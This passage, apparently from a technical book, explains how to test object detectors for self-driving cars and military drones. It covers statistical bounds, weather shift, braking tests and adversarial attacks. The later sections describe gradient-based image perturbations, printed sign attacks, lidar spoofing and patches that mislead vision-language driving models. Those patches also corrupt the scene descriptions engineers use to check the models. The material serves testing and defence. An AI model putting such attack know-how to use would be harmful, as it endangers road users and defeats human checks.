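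Suppose the fleet of a thousand cars gets new weights every month. Each version then drives 300,000 hours and meets about 3,000 pedestrians in its path. Even if it misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is one in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high. Some statistical methods can use evidence from earlier versions, but only if the developer can justify believing that the new version is no worse than the old. Running the new version on old recordings helps support that belief, provided nobody used those recordings for training.

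### Substitutes for driving

Developers have four main ways to learn more than they can from road miles alone: simulation, replay of recorded drives, importance sampling and deliberate searches for failures. All four depend on the test resembling real use.

Simulation can provide millions of encounters, and engineers can compare its results with those from the road. Zhao and colleagues work through a hypothetical example in which a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developers want to be 95% confident that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these results support only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. They reach 95% only after improving the simulator, which brings the simulated near-miss rate to 2.9%.

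They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtain a rate of 2.83%, give or take 0.15 points. That margin applies only to the simulator; the road figure, based on 500 scenarios, still has a margin of about 1.6 points. The check is much weaker for rare failures, because 500 road scenarios will usually contain none, and a simulator that also produces none will match the road results whether or not it is accurate. Zhao and colleagues argue that developers then need other evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models.

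Replay means running new software on recorded drives. The images are real, but they don't change in response to the software's decisions. If the new detector would have made the car brake earlier, every later frame shows the scene from the wrong place. A recording in which the car braked also doesn't show what would have happened if it hadn't, so engineers have to reconstruct that by simulation.

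*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that tests on recordings often penalise a sensible path because the human driver chose another. Newer scores that check for collisions and leaving the road do better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between such a score and results in a simulator where the car's actions affected what happened next. The comparison covered only eight driving systems, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Small deviations that grow over time may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

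Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weights the results by how often each situation occurs in use. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van in one of every 10,000 encounters, but developers use this situation for half of their 10,000 tests. The detector fails in 50 of those 5,000 tests, or 1%, and in none of the 5,000 ordinary ones. The estimated failure rate in use is 0.0001 × 1%, or one in a million encounters.

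However, 5,000 ordinary tests without a failure show only that the failure rate in ordinary encounters is probably below 3/5,000, which is 600 times the estimate. The method saves testing only if the developers already have good reason to believe that failures are confined to the situations they chose, and know how common those situations are. If children step out from behind vans ten times as often as assumed, the estimated rate is ten times too low.

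Searching for conditions that make a detector fail shows engineers what to fix, but not how often a car will meet those conditions. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, added artificial fog, rain, snow and lighting effects to 100 images and raised the intensity until each of four detectors first failed. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A search could find many faults like these, and fixing them would hardly make the system safer.

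In their model, targeted tests are not always better than random driving at finding faults. A fault that causes one failure in 10,000 encounters has a 37% chance of going undetected after 10,000 random encounters. Suppose instead that the 10,000 tests are divided equally among 100 types of situation, and the fault occurs in only one type. If that type makes up 0.1% of driving, the detector fails in a tenth of such cases, and 100 tests will almost certainly reveal the fault. If it makes up 20% of driving, the detector fails in only one such case in 2,000, and the fault has a 95% chance of going undetected.

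### Testing with dozens of trials

A military tester may have one captured launcher, a few weeks on a range and enough money for 30 flights. If the detector finds the launcher every time, the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. With one miss, it is about 15%. The tester can accept a lower confidence level, an option that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small medical trials. At 80% confidence, 30 flights without a miss give a bound of 5.2%. These figures apply only to conditions like those of the test, so the tester learns little about another launcher under netting from 30 flights past the same launcher in the same field.

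Each flight gives more information if testers record the distance at which the detector first finds the launcher, rather than only a pass or a failure. Suppose the detector must find the launcher from 2.5 kilometres away, and in 12 flights it first detects it at an average of 4 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kilometres. Counting these flights as 12 passes gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate. Using the distances gives a bound below 5%, provided they follow a normal distribution. They would not if the detector occasionally missed the launcher altogether for a reason other than distance, such as an unusual viewing angle.

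Testers can also combine the trials with earlier evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes this for automated cars, using evidence from design and verification. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for only a few beliefs and then assumes the least favourable situation that fits them. Suppose that before the flights an assessor is 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%, and the force needs it to be at most 5%. The least favourable possibilities are a rate of exactly 1% and one just above 5%. After 30 clean flights, the confidence that the requirement holds is

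0.9 × 0.99³⁰ / (0.9 × 0.99³⁰ + 0.1 × 0.95³⁰) = 97%.

An assessor who started at 50% would reach only 78%. Most of the final confidence comes from the earlier evidence, so a reviewer should examine that evidence at least as carefully as the flights.

Testing for false alarms costs much less than testing for misses because the tester does not need a launcher, so even a small budget can measure this dangerous error well. To show that the false-alarm rate is below the 0.05% required in the launcher example, the tester must run the detector on about 6,000 different vehicles of other types and get no false alarms. A drone could film that many in a few friendly towns, although lorries in the war zone may look different.

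## Testing under weather, places and objects missing from the training data

A detector's measured accuracy holds only for conditions like those of the test, and a car or drone will eventually encounter others. Engineers can find out how the detector performs in other conditions by testing it on images that differ from its training data in a known way. The images may differ in quality, location, objects or date.

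### How each kind of shift causes errors

Fog, rain, glare, darkness, dirt and blur degrade the image itself. Fog is the easiest to calculate. Droplets scatter light, so the share of an object's contrast that reaches a camera at distance d is

c = e^(−βd),

where β describes how thick the fog is. Meteorologists put the limit of visibility at about the distance where c falls to 5%, which is 3/β. When visibility is 150 metres, a pedestrian 23 metres away (the stopping distance from 50 km/h) keeps 63% of her contrast. At 93 metres, the stopping distance from 110 km/h, she keeps 16%. The network's filters respond more weakly to her outline, her confidence score falls, and the threshold may remove her.

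Darkness also causes blur, because the camera needs a longer exposure. If a car turns at 20 degrees per second and its camera has 32 pixels per degree, a thirtieth-of-a-second exposure smears each point across 21 pixels. That is more than twice the width of a pedestrian 93 metres away, who spans about 9 pixels.

Vans, road markings and vegetation look different in a new place, even if the images are sharp. A network that used the surroundings to help identify objects can then make mistakes, as Shaya's radar network did.

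New objects cause errors because the network has no class for them, or because it learned a class from examples that all looked alike. For example, if the training images contain few people wearing reflective strips at night, the network may not give a high "pedestrian" score to a person who appears as bright bands on a black shape.

Gradual change is harder to notice. Lenses collect scratches, manufacturers release new vehicle models and e-scooters become more common. If pedestrian recall falls from 95% to 92.6% over a year, engineers need to label about 1,600 pedestrians at the start and another 1,600 at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

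### Artificial corruptions

A corruption benchmark degrades the images of an ordinary test set by fixed amounts. The labels stay valid because the objects have not moved. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best-known one, ImageNet-C, for image classification in 2019. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, compression, snow, frost and fog, to object detection at five strengths each.

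Across all 75 combinations, Faster R-CNN kept an average of 60% of its clean score on the simple photographs of Pascal VOC, 50% on COCO, and only 33% on the street scenes of Cityscapes, which contain many small objects. A stronger backbone raised its COCO score by about 5 points on both clean and corrupted images. More elaborate later layers helped less, probably because they cannot recover information that the backbone has lost.

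The largest recent benchmark, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), covers 61 detectors. It adds eight newer corruptions, including fog that thickens with distance and blur from camera movement. Accuracy on clean images has risen faster than accuracy on corrupted ones. Detectors with transformer backbones held up better than most convolutional ones, and network size mattered only moderately. Nearly all the detectors failed on the more realistic fog and motion blur, including some of the strongest on clean images.

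Pettersen and Zhu raised the intensity of artificial weather in steps of 2.5% of full strength until each detector failed. Averaged over seven conditions, Faster R-CNN first failed at 71.9%, YOLOv5s at 43.0% and the much newer YOLOv11s at 43.5%. YOLOv11s failed at a slightly higher intensity than YOLOv5s in fog (61.1% against 59.0%) but at a lower intensity in snow (15.1% against 19.3%).

Pettersen and Zhu treat the average fog level at first failure, 70% for Faster R-CNN, as the limit above which the detector becomes dangerous. This limit is too high, because the detector has already failed on many images, perhaps half of them, before the fog gets that thick. A safety limit should be low enough that failures are still rare. The test also compares each result with the detector's own output on the clean image, so an object it missed there never counts as a failure. And nobody knows what "70%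 fog" means in metres of visibility, as Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge.

### Recordings of real bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. They then tested them on ACDC, a dataset recorded in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five, had these AP scores (out of 100, at an IoU of 0.5):

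| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in the night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 65.2 | 2,000 |
| Person | 63.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 | 57.5 | 41.8 | 829 |
| Bus | 62.3 | 69.3 | 29.9 | 26.0 | 13.9 | 57 |
| Truck | 63.4 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 39.2 | 5.7 | 22 |
| Average | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 | |

At night, the average score across object types halved for all five detectors, but much of that drop came from buses and trucks, and the night images contain very few of them. The score for people fell by about a third. Fog lowered the score for people by 10%, but the average does not reflect this drop, partly because the score for buses, based on just 23 of them, improved.

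At night, YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55% to 36%, while its precision barely changed (75% to 74%). Darkness mainly made the model miss more people, while the detections it did report were almost as likely to be correct. A run-time check based only on reported boxes would therefore detect little of this decline.

A model can lose a smaller share of its score than another and still perform worse. Faster R-CNN lost 50% of its score at night, the smallest share, while YOLO11m lost 54%. But Faster R-CNN started lower, and its night score of 27.8 was still below YOLO11m's.

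These drops are caused by the change of country as well as the weather. BDD100K was recorded on American roads and ACDC in Switzerland, where the buses, for example, look different. Comparing results on ACDC's bad-weather images with results on its clear-weather images of the same places would separate the effect of weather from that of location.

Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, recorded four kinds of route in six conditions, plus a campus in good light, and labelled 30 images for each of the 25 combinations. They compared YOLOv8 with two much larger networks, the transformer detector Co-DETR and the open-vocabulary detector SAM3. None of the three had trained on these roads. Averaging the published scores over the four routes gives:

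| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun or other direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |

Darkness again lowered scores the most. All three networks had their worst result on an unlit highway, where even SAM3 scored only 26.8. For YOLOv8, the place mattered at least as much as the weather. Its average ranged from 24.3 on the highway to 43.6 on rural roads, and in fog it scored 16.8 on the highway and 53.1 on rural roads. However, the scores for single combinations of place and weather are unreliable because each is based on only 30 images. On the campus, SAM3 scored higher in fog (68.9) than in good light (49.6), probably because of the objects that happened to be in the pictures.

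### How well artificial weather predicts real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this question on networks that assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They trained the networks on Cityscapes and compared their scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on ACDC. The correlation was 0.76 over all conditions and 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for night.

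The weak results have plausible causes. The standard artificial fog ignores distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. Artificial frost predicted real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did. The comparison used a brightness corruption to stand in for night, but the standard version of that corruption makes images lighter.

Darkening daytime images does not show how well a detector works at night. The detectors that Pettersen and Zhu tested kept working, on average, until the image was between 88% and 99% dark, and they concluded that the detectors can work through the night. But the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost half their average score in real darkness. A sharp daytime photograph keeps most of its detail until it is almost black, whereas a real night image also contains sensor noise, blur and glare from headlights.

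Even a correlation of 0.87 only means that networks which do well in artificial snow tend to do well in real snow. It doesn't give the number of pedestrians they will miss. Artificial corruptions are therefore useful for rejecting weak detectors and finding conditions worth testing, but a developer needs real recordings to set a limit.

### Reflective clothing and pedestrian braking

Tests of production cars include everything between the camera and the brakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, ran 167 night-time trials with three 2023 cars. Each approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, varied its clothing and the street lighting. The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru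 in 2%. The table shows the average share of its speed that each car shed before impact:

| Clothing and light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams, any street lighting | 0% | 53–62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips on limbs and joints, low beams, any street lighting | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one trial |

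Reflective strips on the limbs help human drivers recognise a moving person, but the Honda and the Mazda did not brake at any light level for a mannequin wearing them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips break up the human outline. At least one of these two cars had radar as well as cameras, since two of the three cars tested did. The tests used one car of each model and at most three trials per condition, but such a consistent failure to brake is hard to explain by chance.

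The strips were on black clothing, but road workers wear them on fluorescent material. *Pedestrian detection technologies show improvement at nighttime* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, tested that combination on four newer cars, a Honda Accord, Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3, using a mannequin in the most visible class of US safety clothing. By day the clothing did no harm, and the cars avoided 95% of collisions. At night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

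AAA found that overall night-time avoidance had risen from 0% in its 2019 tests to 60%. The two rounds of tests used different cars, so the rise is evidence of progress across the market, not in any one system. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that, on real roads, pedestrian braking in an earlier generation of cars cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads.

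Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design for the test. Varying the clothes would make that harder.

### Flashing emergency lights

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) count 16 crashes in which a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance engaged hit a parked emergency vehicle. To test whether the emergency vehicles' lights could contribute to such crashes, they put flashing blue and red lights on a Honda Civic, filmed it with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, and ran four open-source detectors on the video.

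The detectors reported the car with scores above 0.9 when the lights were off, but the scores fluctuated when the lights were on, falling below 0.4 in three of the detectors. One detector gave the car 0.98 in a frame without the lights and 0.03 in a frame with them. Footage from six other driver-assistance cameras showed similar fluctuations.

In a separate recording with a flashing blue light, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate as the light. A car at 110 km/h travels 24 metres during each 0.77-second cycle. Three tracking programs did not make up for the lost detections. The effect was small in daylight.

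Feldman and colleagues did not have Tesla's own software, so their experiment cannot explain the crashes. Investigators have named driver distraction as a main cause of those. But the weakness appeared in all four detectors, probably because of a gap in the training data. Almost none of the 100,000 labelled images in BDD100K show emergency lights at night. The US road safety regulator told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights.

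### Images from the air

Changing the viewing angle changes which parts of a target the camera records. When a tank 2.4 metres high and 3.5 metres wide is filmed from the side at a depression angle of 15 degrees, the roof takes up 28% of the tank's height in the image, and the tracks and hull take up the rest. At 60 degrees the roof takes up 72%, so little of the wheels is visible to a network that learned to recognise tanks by them. Shaya's radar tests at depression angles missing from the training data showed the same kind of loss.

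The season and the sensor also change the image. Snow covers the markings and edges of a parked vehicle, and bare trees expose vehicles that leaves would have hidden. A thermal camera records a different contrast in January than in July, and a new radar with finer resolution shows patterns that the old one blurred together. A force that tests only with last summer's recordings can't tell how these changes affect recognition, and it can't estimate the effects from the results for self-driving cars.

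### What the remedies achieve

The easiest remedy is augmentation, or altering training images to imitate bad conditions. Michaelis and colleagues repainted their training images in the styles of random paintings, which made texture less informative and forced the network to rely more on shape. This improved robustness to all 15 types of corruption. Training on one specific corruption is less useful, because earlier experiments they cite found that the benefit did not carry over to other types.

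Pettersen and Zhu tested a student racing team's detector for track cones by measuring how strong bad conditions could get before it failed. Training with artificial weather and extra cone images raised the average failure point from 83.9% to 89.6% of full strength. For sun flare, it rose from 65% to 92.5%. In snow, the original detector failed at 72.4%, but even the best retrained version failed earlier, at 69.7%. Two further rounds of training, one of which included natural images of bad conditions, brought no more overall improvement.

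Large-scale pretraining seems to give the biggest gain. In the bad conditions that Gohari and colleagues tested, Co-DETR averaged 53 and SAM3 averaged 56, compared with 34 for YOLOv8. The two models also differ from YOLOv8 in size and design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gain. Both models are too slow for a car's emergency braking.

Domain adaptation uses unlabelled images from the new conditions. In one version, a second network is trained to classify images as clear or foggy from the detector's features, while the detector is trained to produce features that prevent this. Another version translates images from one condition to the other. Feldman and colleagues trained a network to remove the flare of emergency lights and combined it with a detector retrained on night images with artificial lights. For two detectors, the average confidence for cars rose by 0.20 and the lowest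 scores by 0.33, with processing at 30 to 50 frames a second. About 1,000 of the training images came from the same collection of online videos used for testing, so the gain on other footage may be smaller. Existing flare-removal programs made the pictures look better but hardly improved detection.

Retraining on local data is the most direct remedy. Gohari and colleagues used SAM3 to label their images automatically, then retrained YOLOv8 on them. Its average rose from 34.2 to 50.2, with a gain of 28.7 points in highway fog and no loss of speed. However, the test images came from the same drives as the training images, which were only half a second apart, so the retrained network may have learned those particular roads. A fair test would use a town where nobody had collected training data.

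### From a test to an operating restriction

A test plan starts with a physical scale for each condition. For example, fog can be measured in metres of visibility, rain in millimetres per hour, darkness in lux and dirt by the share of the lens it covers. Artificially corrupted images can then show roughly where on each scale the detector starts to fail. Real recordings are expensive, so they should be made mostly on either side of that point, and each whole approach to a pedestrian should count as one trial.

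Suppose a camera system at 110 km/h may report at most 2% of pedestrians too late, because other sensors cover the rest. The developers record 300 encounters in each band of fog. All the figures are illustrative:

| Visibility | Pedestrians reported too late | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Meets the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 m | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | Yes |
| 300–500 m | 1 of 300 | 1.6% | Yes |
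| 150–300 m | 3 of 300 | 2.6% | Not shown |
| Under 150 m | 24 of 300 | about 11% | No |

With three late reports, the measured rate is only 1%, but the true rate could well be above 2%. The developers must either collect more encounters in that band or set the limit at 300 metres. The same table for children, or for people in reflective clothing, might give a different limit, and the strictest limit should apply.

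In fog, slowing down may be better than stopping. Since β is 3 divided by the visibility V, the contrast remaining at distance d is e^(−3d/V), which depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility. If a car that needs 93 metres to stop passes the test at a visibility of 300 metres, slowing to 60 km/h, which cuts its stopping distance to 31 metres, should give it the same contrast at a visibility of 100 metres. The pedestrian would also be three times as tall in the image. Developers would need to test this prediction, because headlights reflecting off fog can make it wrong and a wet road lengthens the stopping distance.

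The car must also be able to apply a restriction, which means measuring visibility itself. US regulators have opened an investigation into whether Tesla's driver-assistance software detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras.

A military tester can rarely fill such a table. Thirty flights past a launcher without a miss gave an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate. If those flights are divided equally among grassland, forest edge and snow, each terrain gets ten, and ten flights without a miss give a bound of 26%. The tester may do better to fly all thirty over one kind of terrain and restrict the detector to that terrain, and to the season and viewing angles tested, until there is money for more flights.

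## Testing against deliberate deception

An attacker can search for a detector's weaknesses and design an object to exploit them. Tests in bad weather or with random noise reveal little about these adversarial inputs, because neither weather nor random noise is designed to exploit the detector. A tester has to search for adversarial inputs as an attacker would.

### Why small designed changes mislead a network

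Training lowers the loss L by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker with a copy of the network can use the same calculus in reverse, leaving the weights alone and adjusting the image so that the loss rises. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where f is the network and ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. In words, the attacker wants the small change that makes the output as wrong as possible. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, describe a quick approximate solution:

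δ = ε · sign(∂L/∂x).

This moves every pixel value by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

Small changes to an image can deceive a network because their effects add up over many pixels. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box of 40 by 100 pixels, which contains 12,000 colour values, and that changing one value by one brightness level out of 255 shifts the network's raw score z by 0.0002. Changing every value by two levels, each in the direction that lowers z, reduces z by 12,000 × 2 × 0.0002 = 4.8. If z was 2.3, it falls to −2.5 and the confidence score falls from 0.91 to 0.08, although the picture looks the same to a person. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift z by only about 0.04.

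### What a physical pattern must survive

An attacker in the street cannot edit the camera's pixels and has to print or paint a pattern on an object. The same pattern then has to work in every image the camera takes as the car approaches. The attacker therefore looks for the pattern p that solves

maximise the average, over conditions t, of L(f(A(x, p, t)), y),

where A(x, p, t) is the scene x with the pattern in place, as it would look from a certain distance and angle and in a certain light. Averaging over many conditions rules out patterns that work from only one spot.

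Distance severely limits deception because fine details that mislead a network at close range disappear farther away. For a camera with 32 pixels per degree, a sign 75 centimetres wide spans about 137 pixels at 10 metres but only 15 at 93 metres.

The attacker often has no copy of the target network and must design the pattern on a different one, so it may not transfer to the target. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an older pattern meant to pass for a stop sign. YOLOv3, the detector used to design it, detected a stop sign in 98.6% of images, but YOLOv4 did so in only 0.9%. Attacks made with better methods transfer more often. In *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods*, Inkawhich (2021) found that attacks aimed at a network's internal features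 transferred well, even when the attacker's network had been trained on different data.

### From altered stop signs to cars on sale

The earliest experiments, which Lopez Pellicer and colleagues date to 2013, changed only image files. Later experiments used physical objects. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation from The Economist, describes a plastic turtle made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017, which a network classified as a rifle because of the pattern on its shell. In 2018 researchers caused research networks to misread or miss stop signs by putting stickers on the signs.

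For years, few researchers tested such signs on commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues list six studies of printed sign attacks from 2017 to 2024. Only two of those studies tested a commercial car, and each used a single model. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024. They do not name the four but say they are among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

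The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, and designed each one using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. This produced six altered versions of a stop sign and six of a 25 mph speed limit sign. They drove each car towards each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

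| Car and function | Unaltered sign displayed | Attacks that hid the sign | Car stores signs it has detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run. The other two hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% the original papers reported for transfer between research networks.

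Those earlier rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2, with a reported transfer rate of 18.9%, was one of the two attacks that defeated Car 2. FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial model. A manufacturer therefore cannot infer from published rates whether its own car is vulnerable and has to test it.

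With only three runs per combination, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

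### Why a stored sign is hard to hide and easy to fake

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its location, a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds. The researchers discovered the design by showing a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute and then driving the car past the spot. The three cars responded to the hidden sign in every run.

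To hide a sign from a car that stores the signs it detects, an attacker must fool the detector throughout the car's approach. If a pattern hides the sign in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that the sign stays hidden for 20 frames is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Showing the car a false sign is much easier, because one detection may be enough. If the detector reports the false sign in only 10% of frames, the chance of at least one report in 20 frames is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real difference between the two attacks is probably smaller, because errors in neighbouring frames are correlated and a car may need several frames before it stores a sign.

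Wang and colleagues allow for this by dividing the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the approach is d metres long, the car drives at speed v and storing takes time t, there are m = d/(v·t) stretches. With fⱼ as the chance that the sign stays hidden in stretch j, the chance that it stays hidden throughout is

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.

They applied this to attackers who had a full copy of a research network. RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames but, by this formula, in only 6.6% of approaches. RP2 worked in every frame between 25 and 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres away. SIB hid the sign in 87.1% of frames and, by the same formula, in 45.1% of approaches.

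By the same formula, the low speed of the car-park tests made it unusually difficult to hide a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the system takes one second to store a sign and the pattern has a 90% chance of hiding it in each second, the sign stays hidden throughout about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The attacks might therefore succeed more often on a real road.

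Memorisation also cannot be the whole explanation. Car 1 had no such memory, yet it displayed the stop sign in all 18 attack runs. The only car that an attack defeated, Car 2, had this memory.

False signs have succeeded far more often against production cars. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or logos but are detected as signs. They drove two commercial car models past the pictures ten times in each set-up, and the cars displayed the false sign, a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning, in 97% of runs. When they showed such pictures to 121 people, only 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign. People rely mainly on a sign's lettering, while the networks relied more on shape and colour.

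Success in those drives meant that a symbol appeared on the car's display. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where a car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. A detector reported the false stop sign in 85% of frames in sunshine and 48% at night.

### Lidar and driving models

An attacker can deceive lidar by sending it laser pulses that it records as echoes. The false points can create an object or overwrite a real one. Earlier experiments had used stationary cars or speeds of up to 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a car travelling at 60 km/h, beginning about 110 metres away. They removed an object from its lidar data with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away. The car needs about 31 metres to stop, so it could not stop in time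 if the object reappeared at 20 metres.

Some newer lidars mark their pulses so that they can reject pulses from other sources. A second attack, designed for these lidars, succeeded every time at distances down to 40 metres. A car would still have room to stop if the object reappeared at that point. In a test of a complete vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program, the car crashed into a mock-up of a parked car.

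*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that even plain mirrors made objects appear in lidar data or disappear from it, and caused the driving software Autoware to make dangerous manoeuvres. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false pulses to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, then detected the attack by comparing that estimate with data from the vehicle's motion sensors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, finds that removing an object from the sensor data leads to a collision only if the attack hides the object almost continuously until it is close and the car gives lidar more weight than its other sensors.

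Driving networks that work without an object list are also vulnerable. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a printed-style patch against several end-to-end planners on a recorded drive. The two worst affected collided in 33.3% of cases with the patch, up from 16.7% without it. These rates equal one in three and one in six, so they may be based on very few scenes. The patch never caused the planners to leave the road or choose the wrong lane direction.

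An attack on a vision-language model can corrupt both the driving command and the written account of the scene that engineers might use to check it. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) used one camouflage method to make several of these models give wrong commands. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tests patches on such models without access to their weights, but only in a simulator.

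### Camouflage and decoys

In June 2026, Russian military trucks in occupied parts of Ukraine began to appear with bold black and white stripes. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* links the paint to Ukrainian drone attacks on supply roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Painting the stripes does not require a copy of the drone's neural network. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained to RFE/RL that the stripes make a truck an out-of-distribution input, because it no longer looks like the trucks in the training images.

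Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Engineers would need thousands of images of striped trucks to retrain a detector, but the crews could then change the paint. A truck painted with swirls has already appeared. Russia has used an older measure since 2023, laying tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a plane covered in this way.

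A person is much harder to deceive with stripes, and Infobae notes that people still steer most combat drones. Stripes may even help these operators by making a truck conspicuous in open country. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* adds that paint may have little effect on thermal cameras. Neither RFE/RL nor Infobae reports how often striped trucks escape attack, so the benefit of the stripes is unproven.

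Patterns computed against a particular detector should be more effective than improvised paint, but the drone's height limits the detail they can use. In a drone image a kilometre wide, a pixel may cover 26 centimetres, so details much smaller than half a metre vanish. The pattern must also keep working as the drone descends and records finer detail. In a small-scale demonstration in 2022, Du, Chen and colleagues at the University of Adelaide placed printed patterns on and around cars and greatly lowered a detector's scores for the cars when viewed from above.

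Decoys work by causing false alarms. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto bare concrete. If an army places 100 decoys among 50 launchers and a detector reports 90% of both, only a third of its reports are right, even with no other false alarms. A painted outline has no engine heat and casts no shadow, so a thermal camera or a low viewing angle can expose it. An inflatable launcher with a heater inside is harder to rule out.

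### The limits on altering a radar image

Paint has little effect on a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image because the image records radio echoes. Attackers could instead use corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that send radar waves back towards their source. Each reflector adds a bright spot whose position, strength and shape depend on the laws of reflection, the radar's resolution and the direction of the radar. Attackers using reflectors therefore cannot set each pixel separately, as they could if they had access to the image file.

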